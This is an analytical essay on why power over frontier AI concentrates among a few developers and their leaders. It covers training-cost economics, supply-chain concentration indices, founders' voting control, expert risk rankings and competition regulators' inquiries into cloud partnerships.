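# Why power concentrates among a few AI developers: structural and individual explanations

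## What is concentrated, and what counts as an explanation

A small number of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence systems, and in most of those companies a few people hold enough votes to decide almost any question. These companies are frontier developers, meaning they train AI models at or near the highest capability of the time. The main American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX (which absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI in early 2026). Alibaba and DeepSeek are among the leaders in China. People who try to explain why so few hold so much power tend to cite either costs, laws and competitive pressure or the character and choices of particular leaders, such as Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI or Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. They disagree about whether power over AI would be as concentrated if other people had led these companies, and observation alone can't settle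 that.

The sociologist Max Weber defined power as the probability that someone in a social relationship can carry out their own will despite resistance. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, adapt this to AI and define power as an actor's ability to get the outcomes it favours, even if others object. They call a concentration of power "extreme" only if it meets three conditions: AI lets one actor or a small group gain power, that actor or group uses it to severely disempower most people, and the arrangement becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. Nothing described below meets all three. By Weber's definition, a large market share is a sign of power, but a company with few customers could also have a lot of power, for instance if it alone decides whether a dangerous capability reaches the public.

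Power over AI can concentrate in two ways. Concentration between firms means that a few companies hold most of the capability, the sales or the compute (the chips and data centres that train and run AI models). Concentration within firms means that a few people inside a company can make its decisive choices without an effective check. Either can exist without the other. Fifty developers of equal size, each controlled by its founder, would have concentration only within firms, while a monopoly with scattered shareholders who elect its board every year would have it only between firms. An argument about the price of data centres may therefore explain the small number of companies very well without explaining why Musk can't be removed from his job at one of them.

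### The supply chain and how to measure it

The AI industry has four layers, starting with chips. Nvidia designs most of them and, according to figures collected by Stead and Hobbs, had 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors. Cloud companies buy the chips, install them in data centres and rent them out. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of global AI compute. Frontier developers use that compute to train models. The last layer is applications, such as chatbots, coding assistants and AI features in office software.

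Anthropic and OpenAI stand out among developers that earn money mainly by selling access to models. Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). OpenAI ended November with annualized revenue of $50 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*. Anthropic's quarterly revenue multiplied by four is about $68 billion, which puts it ahead, though the two measures are not quite the same. Google and Meta use their models in search, advertising and social media, so their share of this layer is hard to measure. No single company dominates applications as a whole, but the developers sell those too, and Anthropic overtook OpenAI in 2026 largely through coding and productivity tools.

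The layers also overlap, so developers are less independent than a list of them suggests. Google designs its own AI chips, runs a cloud, trains the Gemini models and puts them in its own products. This is vertical integration, in which one company owns several stages of supply. Companies are also linked by shareholdings. Amazon and Google each held a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the price of its November 2026 share offering, and AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought another $26 billion of its shares in a private sale alongside the offering. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after the October 2025 restructuring and before later funding rounds, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures under new foundation Microsoft takes 27 percent stake*.

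Economists usually measure concentration between firms with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squared market shares of all the firms in a market:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

If four firms have shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. The shares are squared to give large firms extra weight, so the 40 per cent firm contributes more than half of the total. If the two smallest firms merged, the index would rise by 400, to 3,400. A pure monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal firms score 1,000.

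The 2023 Merger Guidelines from the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission classify a market as highly concentrated when the index exceeds 1,800, down from 2,500 in the 2010 version. A merger that raises the index by more than 100 points in such a market is presumed unlawful, and this would include the merger in the example. The chip layer is far above the threshold, since Nvidia's share alone contributes 83² = 6,889 points. Cloud is less clear. If Amazon, Microsoft and Google split two-thirds of AI compute equally, they would contribute about 1,480 points between them, and whether the total passes 1,800 depends on how unequal the real split is and who owns the remaining third. For frontier models, the answer depends on how one defines the market. Counting revenue leaves out open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that others can run and adapt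 them without paying for access.

Market power is a firm's ability to hold its prices above the competitive level, or its quality below it, without losing so many customers that doing so becomes unprofitable. A high index doesn't establish that firms have this power, because a market can have few sellers who compete hard. OpenAI's autumn seems to be an example. Its annualized revenue was roughly flat for two months, and Hindustan Times attributes much of this to the lacklustre debut of GPT-6.2. A company with strong market power would not normally suffer so quickly from one disappointing release. Two months at one company are weak evidence about Nvidia or the cloud providers, but they are a reason not to infer market power from the number of firms alone.

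### Who controls each developer

Inside the firms, the relevant form of power is voting control, which means having enough votes to decide shareholder meetings, often through shares with extra votes. SpaceX is the clearest case. Its Class B shares carry ten votes each, while the Class A shares on sale to the public carry one. Mint's *How SpaceX's IPO cements Elon Musk's grip on the company* puts Musk's holding at around 94% of Class B and roughly 85% of all votes before the June 2026 listing. The offering can't have changed his share of the votes much, since it raised less than 5% of the company's value at the offer price. Wang and Binnie (2026), in *Only Elon Musk can fire Elon Musk from SpaceX, filing shows*, also reported a provision under which only a vote of Class B holders can remove him as chief executive or chair. The Harvard law professor Lucian Bebchuk told them that this is uncommon.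 Normally the board decides whether to dismiss a chief executive, and a controlling shareholder who dislikes the decision has to replace the board.

Anthropic's arrangement is more unusual because different groups control the shareholder vote and the board. Its seven co-founders jointly hold one special share with 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters. Each founder has one vote on how to use that share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so Dario Amodei, the chief executive, cannot direct it alone. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the trust has no direct power to dismiss Amodei and would have to act through the directors it elects. The founders also have ties to the board. Anthropic is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, so it does not need an independent nominating committee.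 KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that it is using this exemption to seat Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario's sister, on that committee.

Shares give their holders less control at OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of the operating company and can replace them at any time. Altman sits on the Foundation's board with seven independent directors.

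| Developer | Who can appoint or remove the chief executive | Who holds voting control | Position as of |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The company's board, all of whose members the OpenAI Foundation appoints and can replace | The Foundation, through special voting rights | Mid-2026; still private in December 2026 |
| Anthropic | The board; the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of seven directors | Seven co-founders jointly, with 50.1% on general matters | November 2026 |
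| Google (Alphabet) | The board, which the two founders can replace if they vote together | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with just over half | End of 2024 |
| Meta | The board, which Zuckerberg, himself chief executive, can replace | Zuckerberg, with about three-fifths | Early 2025 |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Holders of Class B shares, in effect Musk himself | Musk, with roughly 85% | Shortly before the June 2026 listing |
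| Alibaba | The board; a partnership of senior managers can nominate a majority of directors | No single holder; one vote per share | 2025 |
| DeepSeek | Its founder and chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, as majority owner | Liang, through a large majority stake | Early 2025 |

The older entries may be off by a few percentage points if founders have since sold or converted shares. OpenAI's entry may change more, since the company could go public in 2027. The table covers only formal rights, which can overstate or understate a party's actual power. OpenAI's board had the right to dismiss Altman and did so in November 2023, but it took him back within days. The Chinese state can overrule a founder through powers that don't appear in a share register, as regulators did in 2020 when they halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate.

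This table does not prove that the leaders are the cause, because share structures that give insiders extra votes have become standard among founder-led technology companies, as Wang and Binnie note. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, finds models for Anthropic's version at other founders' companies and at the New York Times. If investors will accept such terms from almost any promising founder, we should expect a founder to have control, whoever that founder is. The clause that lets only Musk fire Musk goes beyond the norm, so it is better evidence that a particular person mattered.

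### The counterfactual test

An explanation is structural if it holds that costs, rules and incentives would have produced much the same result whoever was in charge, and individual if it holds that the result depended on who was in charge and what they chose. To tell which is right, one has to ask counterfactually whether the outcome would change with a different leader in the same market under the same laws, and whether it would change with the same leader in a different market or under different laws. The answer may be yes to both, in which case both explanations are partly right and it makes little sense to ask what percentage of the result belongs to each.

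How much individuals explain depends on how the outcome is described. If the outcome is "fewer than ten companies can train a frontier model", replacing one chief executive with another would probably not change it. But the outcome "Anthropic is one of those companies" depends on particular people. A group quit OpenAI in 2020, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* recounts, and Anthropic would not exist if they had stayed. The choice of replacement also matters. Replacing Musk with a random citizen is a more drastic change than replacing him with whoever would probably have got the job without him, and the second comparison is the one that shows what his presence added.

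Three things need explaining: that power concentrates at all, who ends up with it, and how they use it. An explanation can account for one of these and not another. Economies of scale (average cost falls as output grows, usually because a large fixed cost is spread over more sales) might guarantee that only a few developers survive without affecting which ones do. Two founders with identical voting rights could also make opposite decisions about releasing the same model. Much of the argument between the two camps arises because one is explaining why so few people hold power and the other is explaining who they are.

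Musk's two big companies come close to a clean test of structural against individual explanations, which is rare in history. Tesla, his car maker, has a single class of shares with one vote each. A shareholder with nine shares sued over Musk's 2018 pay package and won, although Musk got the package back on appeal late in 2025. At SpaceX, Mint reports, a provision of Texas law stops shareholders who together hold less than 3% of the stock from suing, and a compulsory arbitration clause rules out class actions. Musk leads both companies, but their different rules place very different checks on him, which seems to support the structural explanation.

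This point is weaker than it looks because Musk helped choose the rules. SpaceX picked its share structure while he controlled the company. Tesla moved to Texas after a Delaware court struck down his pay, then limited shareholder lawsuits to those with large stakes. On a Tesla earnings call in July 2025, he said he wanted enough control to steer the company, but "not so much control that I can't be thrown out if I go crazy". SpaceX's terms give him more control than that. When a leader can rewrite the rules meant to constrain him, one can no longer vary the leader while holding the structure fixed, so the counterfactual test gives a less clear answer.

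### How experts rank the risk

People who work on AI risk put concentrated power near the top of their list. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent exercise. It is a Delphi study, a survey in several anonymous rounds in which participants see the group's earlier answers and reasons and can revise their own. Of the 272 experts recruited from 37 countries, 214 finished all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025. For each of 24 risks, experts who claimed knowledge of that area divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the next five years. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to democracy or rights.

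Power centralization ranked fourth on average severity, at 3.47 out of 5, effectively tied with the three risks above it, which all scored 3.49. The experts gave it an 18% chance of catastrophic harm (95% confidence interval 12.1% to 24.8%) if governments and companies carry on as they are, and 11% if they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. For competitive racing between developers, the same sort of effort lowered the estimate from 16.6% to 7%. The panel seems to think that racing is easier to reduce than power centralization, which one member described as "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk". When Saeri and colleagues asked everyone to name their three greatest worries, 23.5% included power centralization, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

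I would not lean on the exact percentages, and the study's own caveats explain why.

The panelists are specialists in AI risk, not forecasters with a track record, and some nominated themselves. Earlier research has found that such experts consider extreme outcomes more likely than skilled generalist forecasters do. Power centralization also has no historical base rate, and the panelists disagreed more about it than about familiar harms such as cybercrime.

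The experts' answers are also hard to use on the question of causes, because they mix concentration between firms with concentration within them. The definition they rated covers power and resources gathering in "certain entities or groups", along with the inequality that follows. The reasons they gave for the risk's persistence were mostly structural: economies of scale in compute, advantages that reinforce themselves once a company has the best models, and companies turning commercial success into political influence. But the experts answered questions only about types of organisation, such as developers, cloud providers and regulators, and not about individual leaders.

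## The case that market structure is the cause

A leading AI model costs a great deal to build and very little to use one more time. According to the structural account, this is the main reason so few companies build one. *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024) makes this argument in the most detail. It is by Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, and Jai Vipra, who works in science and technology studies at Cornell, and *Economic Policy* published the journal version in 2025. The paper covers foundation models, large models that a developer trains once on huge amounts of data and then adapts to many tasks. Korinek and Vipra saw fierce competition between developers in late 2024 and asked what might end it.

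### One training bill, many customers

Foundation models have three kinds of cost. Pre-training, which creates the model, costs the most. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate of $130 million for the compute used to pre-train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023. Fine-tuning, which adapts the model to a particular use, costs far less, and running the model costs even less. In late 2024 OpenAI charged $1 for about 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from its GPT-4o model, which Korinek and Vipra estimate was close to OpenAI's own cost.

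The pre-training bill is the same whether a thousand people use the model or a billion, so the average cost of serving a customer depends on how many there are:

average cost = training cost ÷ units sold + serving cost per unit

Suppose that training a model costs $2 billion and each unit of service costs $1 to supply. A company that sells 1 billion units has an average cost of $3 per unit, $2 for training and $1 for supply. A company that sells 100 million units of the same model has an average cost of $21, because training now costs $20 per unit. At a market price of $3, the large company breaks even and the small one loses $1.8 billion.

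The price could easily fall below $3. Once a company has paid for training, any sale above $1 brings in more than it costs, so a developer short of customers has a reason to keep cutting its price. If the price reaches $1, both companies lose their whole $2 billion. Neither can sustain that for long, so one will probably leave the market.

Economies of scope strengthen the tendency toward concentration. One model can edit text, plan a holiday, check code for errors and give health advice, so its developer can spread the cost of training it over many industries. A company that built a model only for hospitals would have to compete with a general model that customers in other industries had mostly paid for.

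The number of developers that can survive depends on the size of the market as well as the cost of training. If all developers together earn M above their serving costs, and each has to recover a training cost of F, the market can support at most M ÷ F of them. If M is $20 billion and F is $2 billion, the limit is ten developers. If F triples to $6 billion, the limit falls to three, but if M also triples, it stays at ten. Korinek and Vipra see rising training costs as a push towards natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two or more. They say it is unclear whether those costs or expected profits will grow faster.

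One estimate put revenue for the entire generative AI market at $3 billion in 2023. Anthropic alone took in more than five times that in the third quarter of 2026. This growth has probably made room for developers that the 2023 market could not have supported.

### Compute, data and staff

Scarce inputs are an obstacle as well as money. Developers rely on scaling laws, regularities that predict how much a model will improve with more compute. These make large investments less risky, and developers have responded by increasing the compute used in leading models 4.1-fold a year for about 15 years. Chips got cheaper in that time, so spending rose more slowly, by a factor of 3.09 a year. Korinek and Vipra think simple extrapolation could lead to trillion-dollar models by the end of the decade. This looks high even on their own figures, since $130 million in 2023, growing 3.09-fold a year, comes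 to about $350 billion in 2030. They also point out that no sector can grow faster than the whole economy forever.

Good public text is running out, and its owners have started to block access to it. According to one survey, 79% of American news sites blocked OpenAI's web crawlers. Google has YouTube and Meta has Facebook and Instagram, so a data shortage hurts them less than it hurts a start-up. Developers can also train on synthetic data, which other models generate, but generating it takes compute. The data shortage therefore adds to demand for chips, which also favors the companies that have the most chips.

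Skilled researchers prefer employers with plenty of compute and other skilled researchers, so a new developer usually has to pay a premium to hire them away from the leaders. Universities can't easily train more because they are losing their own researchers to industry. The share of new AI PhDs going into industry rose from 21% in 2004 to 73% in 2022.

Talent fits the structural explanation less well than chips do, because researchers can leave a developer and start a rival, as Anthropic's founders did. Scarce talent may favour the leaders in most years and still give rise to their most serious competitor.

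### How the market could tip

A market tips when one company gets so far ahead that customers and investment flow to it and its rivals give up. This happened with online platforms after the early 2000s. Many companies entered and lost money for years before one or a few survivors earned monopoly profits.

Korinek and Vipra find four forces behind that pattern, which are present in AI to different degrees. Economies of scale and scope are similarly large. Network effects, which make a service more valuable to each user as others join, are much weaker, because a user's answers from ChatGPT don't get better when a friend signs up. User data helps improve models, but it isn't the main source of quality. Korinek and Vipra cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that learning from user data can even favour the company that is behind if extra data loses value quickly enough. Inertia matters in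 both industries, since people tend to stay with the product they know.

Foundation models also help write the software for the next foundation model, so the developer with the best internal model may improve fastest. Google said in 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code. If this feedback loop is strong, a small lead grows until nobody else can compete, but rivals can keep up if each improvement is much harder to find than the last. The prediction of a single dominant developer depends more on this loop than on training costs, because a growing market can pay for several large training runs but can't sustain a company whose product falls further behind every month.

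Some developers have already dropped out. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI in exchange for a $650 million licensing deal. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think growing awareness of how few developers the market could support played an important part in all three deals.

They also worry about vertical integration. A company that owns both a scarce input and a model can refuse to sell the input to rival developers or charge them more for it, which economists call foreclosure. When they wrote, Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and was also developing competing models, so it had the means to harm a company that depended on it. Integration also helps companies distribute their models. Google and Microsoft put models into their office software, where they reach people who never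 chose an AI company.

Integration can also lower prices. When separate companies own the chips, the cloud and the model, each adds a profit margin, and a single owner can drop some of those margins. Customers may well benefit, but independent developers find it harder to match the price.

### Concentration further up the supply chain

Developers are the least concentrated part of the industry by the usual measure, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applies the index to the whole supply chain, from AI models back to the minerals in chips and power equipment. Where a source groups small suppliers together, Akimitsu omits their squared shares, so the scores are lower bounds. Each figure also has a grade for the kind of data behind it, from an official count down to a proxy for unpublished data. The last column here shows 10,000 divided by the index,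 which is the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same score.

| Step | Largest share | Index | Equal-sized suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of AI models on one platform | 19% (largest provider) | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (top three together) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip design software | 74% (top three together) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (largest firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
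| Advanced chip packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1 |
| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 | 1 (counting countries) |

Every step of chip making that has a concentration index in Akimitsu's data is above 1,800, the American threshold for a highly concentrated market. Models and cloud services are below that threshold. Lithography machines print a chip's circuits, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines for the most advanced chips. Packaging joins processors and memory into a working AI chip.

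Akimitsu, too, warns against inferring market power from these scores. A firm may have a large share because it is better at the job. It may also be unable to raise its price, because others could easily enter the market or because its customers are powerful. The scores for packaging and lithography deserve more weight than most because buyers have few or no substitutes, but the seller's leverage comes from that lack of substitutes.

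Even then, the leverage may have little to do with price. Akimitsu uses a standard result about costs:

percentage rise in product cost ≈ input's share of cost × percentage rise in input price

Gallium accounts for very little of the cost of a chip. If a metal makes up 0.1% of that cost, doubling its price makes the chip only about 0.1% more expensive. A gallium supplier can therefore do real damage only by cutting off the supply, and China has shown that it is willing to. It required export licences for gallium in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024.

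The low score for AI models is the least reliable number in the table. It comes from a single day, 20 July 2026, on OpenRouter, a platform that passes requests on to many companies' models. Chinese open-weight models drew about 66% of the activity there, which is hard to reconcile with the revenues of Anthropic and OpenAI, so OpenRouter's customers are probably unusual. The market looked much more concentrated when measured by spending at the end of 2023. Korinek and Vipra report shares of 39% for OpenAI, 30% for Microsoft (which was selling OpenAI's models) and 7% for Google, which gives an index of at least 2,470. The market may have become less concentrated since then, but comparing spending with use can't show whether it has.

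A monopoly in chips doesn't explain a shortage of developers. Nvidia should prefer many developers bidding against each other to a few with more bargaining power, and it has invested in several, including OpenAI, Mistral, Inflection and Perplexity. Its position can become a problem when chips are scarce and it has to decide who gets them first. According to Korinek and Vipra, the US Department of Justice was reportedly concerned about those decisions in 2024.

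### Who pays for the data centres

The hyperscalers, which run the largest clouds, have quadrupled their capital spending since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Over a little more than three years, that is growth of roughly 50% a year, much slower than the tripling of training costs that Korinek and Vipra describe. If both trends continued, a single training run would eventually take up the entire budget, so either the growth in training costs will have to slow down or other uses of the data centres will have to shrink.

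Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold most of the world's AI compute, but of the three, only Google also trains frontier models. OpenAI and Anthropic relied on other companies' compute as they grew, and some of those companies were competitors. This dependence matters more when compute is scarce, and there are signs of a shortage. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. A cloud company that can't serve everyone has an obvious incentive to serve its own products first.

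The wait for electricity makes it even harder to catch up by spending. Akimitsu reports that a new American power plant typically waits about five years for a grid connection, up from under two in 2008, and that new transmission lines can take four to eight years to build. Data centres used 4.4% of the country's electricity in 2023, and projections for 2028 range from 6.7% to 12%. A company that already has large sites with power has an advantage that a richer rival can't buy quickly.

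### Prices and entry

In 2024, prices were not high and newcomers were not rare, which suggests that high costs had not yet closed the market. Korinek and Vipra found that OpenAI had cut the cost of generating a given amount of output by 92% in less than 20 months. They thought the market was close to Bertrand competition, in which sellers of nearly identical products undercut each other until the price barely covers the cost of producing one more unit. Meta was giving away its Llama models, which it could afford because it earns its money from advertising.

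The products really were nearly identical. On a popular leaderboard, users compared two anonymous answers and picked the better one, and the difference in score between two models gave the chance that the first would win:

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−difference ÷ 400))

In November 2024, OpenAI's best model led Google's by 37 rating points, which gave it a 55.3% chance of winning a head-to-head comparison. Its chance against the fourth-placed model, from Anthropic, was only 57.7%. About a year earlier, GPT-4 had been well ahead of every other model, but 16 developers had since passed its original version.

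Low prices, and almost any amount of competition today, are consistent with the structural argument, which predicts fierce competition for a while and concentration afterwards. In the worked example above, high fixed costs caused a price war that ended with companies leaving. A price war that went on for many years with most of the companies still there would seriously weaken the argument. Inflection, Adept and Character.ai are evidence for it, and the companies that have entered since are evidence against it.

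Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and its Grok-2 model was among the top three on the leaderboard 17 months later. Korinek and Vipra conclude that the market is open to anyone willing to spend enough. Very few people can spend that much, and Musk also had data from X, the social network he already owned. Staying near the top has been harder. xAI's Grok 4.3 Beta, released in April 2026, scores 148.9 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of language models into one score. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released the same month, scores 161.3.

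The Chinese developers are a bigger problem for the structural case because they have needed so much less compute. In Epoch's table, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in April 2026, scores 149.7, against 150.0 for OpenAI's GPT-5, released eight months earlier. DeepSeek used about 9.7 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train it, roughly a seventh of the estimate for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scores 148.4, slightly above the 147.1 of xAI's Grok 4, with little more than a hundredth of the compute. Epoch labels its compute figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 as speculative, so these ratios could be well off. But the differences are large enough to suggest that catching up with a leading model takes far less compute than getting there first. A follower knows what can be done, has better methods than the leader had at the time, and can sometimes train on the leader's outputs.

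The training cost in the worked example is therefore what a company pays to be first. A company willing to be several months behind pays much less, which also reduces the economies of scale that protect the leaders.

### How much a few months are worth

Many of these followers publish their models' weights. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. Epoch AI had earlier measured a gap of three months and 7 points, so the gap has widened slightly if at all. Some models are further behind. Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 152.7 in June 2026, a little below Google's Gemini 3 Pro from the previous November. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models, open or closed, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

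Whether this is a long time depends on what customers will pay for the newest model. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, think this changed in the summer of 2026. They say nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025, whereas GLM 5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich. If they are right, customers should start to leave or demand lower prices. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue gives no sign that many customers left in the first months, but large companies don't change suppliers in a few weeks, so that quarter can't settle the question.

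Open weights reduce concentration in models more than concentration in compute. Anyone can download Kimi K3, but running it for millions of customers takes a data centre full of chips, which most people would have to rent from the same few cloud providers. Government policy on open-weight models is a separate dispute, because free copies of a very capable model could also be dangerous.

### The same three at the top

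The lead on Epoch's index has changed hands often. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive seven* reports Epoch's count of 17 changes from February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, to the early summer of 2026. The median stay at the top was about seven weeks. GPT-4 led for about a year, and the second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

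Some of these changes may be noise. Epoch AI puts GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 161.0, but each score's uncertainty range spans more than ten points, so either could be the better model. A different choice of tests might give 12 changes or 20, but it would be very unlikely to give another lead as long as GPT-4's.

Leading AI developers' leads over their rivals have become much shorter, which is evidence against the prediction that one company will dominate the market. If better internal models let a developer improve faster than its rivals, leads should have grown longer. One company could still pull far ahead later, when models do more of the research themselves, but Epoch's index shows no sign of this through mid-2026.

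Every record on Epoch's table since February 2024 belongs to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The nearest any other developer came was in July 2025, when Grok 4 matched the score of OpenAI's o3, a model released three months earlier. Meta spent heavily, but its Muse Spark reached 154.6 in April 2026, several points short of the record. Open-weight models lag by four months, and the lead changes more than twice in that time on average. If the feedback loop exists, it might be helping all three leaders at once and slowly separating them from everyone else. The rise in the open-weight lag from three months to four would fit this explanation, but a one-month change is weak evidence when the scores are so uncertain.

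Many challengers also depend on the companies they are challenging, or on others just as large. Korinek and Vipra list Alibaba and Tencent as investors in Moonshot, and Microsoft and Nvidia as investors in the French developer Mistral. At the end of 2023, Nvidia supplied chips to all the leading developers. New model developers can therefore enter the market without much changing who controls compute.

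The evidence supports a moderate version of the structural case. Costs explain why only a handful of companies compete at the frontier, and market growth helps explain why there is still more than one. Costs and growth explain much less about the market for slightly older models, which companies have entered quickly and cheaply.

### Why these companies, and why these people

OpenAI, which began in 2015 as a non-profit, bet on language models before Google did, though an economist applying Korinek and Vipra's analysis that year would have seen Google as the obvious future leader in AI. Google had the money, the data and the data centres, designed its own AI chips, and had bought DeepMind, perhaps the best AI laboratory in the world, in 2014. Its researchers later invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Yet Korinek and Vipra say the rise of language models surprised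 both Google's own laboratory and DeepMind.

Google did recover, as the structural account predicts for a company with its resources. But that account gave no reason to expect OpenAI or Anthropic to reach the top. Both own far less compute than Amazon and Microsoft, neither of which has led Epoch's index since February 2024. High costs limited how many companies could lead, but they don't explain which ones did. That explanation has to include who believed in language models early, who persuaded investors to fund them, and who left to start new companies.

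The argument explains even less about concentration within firms. Expensive training should, if anything, weaken founders' control, since someone who needs tens of billions of dollars normally has to sell shares and the votes attached to them. Musk and the founders of Anthropic raised the money but kept the votes. Scarcity may explain part of this, because an investor who wants a stake in one of the few leading developers has no leverage to negotiate voting rights. But OpenAI raised its money in the same market and bought the same chips, and its chief executive has no voting control.

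## The case that governments failed to prevent it

Governments could have changed several of the conditions that let a few AI developers pull ahead. Competition authorities could have stopped the largest cloud companies from buying stakes in their most promising rivals, and legislatures could have imposed binding duties on frontier developers while they were still small. Critics say that governments did neither in time, and that the industry shaped many of the rules they did write. These two claims need separate evidence, because an authority can miss a harmful deal without being lobbied, and a legislature free of industry influence may still choose not to regulate.

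### The cloud partnerships

In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to answer questions about their partnerships. It used its power to study business practices without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The resulting staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), is based partly on the companies' internal documents.

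Microsoft had put $13.75 billion into OpenAI by then, while Amazon had put $8 billion into Anthropic and Google $2.55 billion, according to public reports that FTC staff collected. Much of this money was due to return to the investors. Anthropic had agreed to spend $4 billion on Amazon's cloud over five years and at least $3 billion on Google's, more than Google had reportedly invested. The staff called this circular spending. The arrangement gave the investor both shares and a large customer, and it limited the investor's losses if the developer failed. One cloud company noted internally that it could then resell the computing capacity or use it itself.

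The rights that came with the shares varied from deal to deal. Amazon and Google reportedly held non-voting stock in Anthropic. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until 2024, and one person sat on both companies' boards for more than three years. At least one contract effectively stopped the developer from releasing a model through its own service before its partner's cloud had it, so the developer couldn't win customers from the partner by offering a better model.

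The cloud companies also learned a great deal about firms they competed with. One saw its partner's weekly revenue figures and customer updates, and one planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. Another described its partnership as a bridge until its own model was competitive. The report omits most names to protect commercial secrets, so it is hard to tell the extent of any single partnership.

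For developers outside these deals, the most worrying evidence is about access to chips. One cloud company complained internally that a few large customers with steep discounts were hoarding scarce chips. In 2023 a cloud company also wrote that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed chips in short bursts. This suggests that the partnerships made it harder for start-ups to enter the market, although the chip shortage would have hurt them anyway. FTC staff did not know whether the shortage had since eased.

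The staff did not conclude that the deals had harmed competition or broken the law. They had studied only three partnerships and had no evidence from rivals or customers. All five commissioners voted to let them publish the report, but two Republicans objected to the part about possible future harms. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, called that part speculation and told readers to skip it or read it very sceptically. He still wanted the FTC to make sure that big technology companies don't control AI developers to reduce a competitive threat. Ferguson became the agency's chair three days later, when Donald Trump returned to office.

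### What the British authority decided

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) spent even longer on Microsoft and OpenAI. It became interested after OpenAI briefly dismissed Altman in November 2023, when, according to the law firm Macfarlanes, there were suggestions that Microsoft had helped bring him back. The CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023) records that the authority asked for comments in December 2023 but did not formally launch the inquiry until 4 March 2025. The next day, it announced that the partnership did not qualify for investigation.

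British merger law distinguishes three levels of control: material influence over a company's policy, de facto control, and a controlling interest. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can review a deal that moves the buyer up a level. It found that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI but had not gained de facto control. Joel Bamford, the CMA's executive director for mergers, warned that this decision was about jurisdiction and did not clear the partnership of competition concerns, as ITPro's *The CMA just dropped its probe into the Microsoft–OpenAI deal* reports.

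The authority had already decided in autumn 2024 that it could not investigate Amazon's or Google's investment in Anthropic. It did treat Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's staff as a merger, but cleared it. The law therefore covered a deal with a developer that was dropping out of the competition, but not the deals with the two that went on to lead it.

All three investments remained in place, though the scrutiny may have had some effect. While the CMA was considering the case, Microsoft gave up its observer seat at OpenAI in July 2024 and its position as exclusive cloud provider in January 2025.

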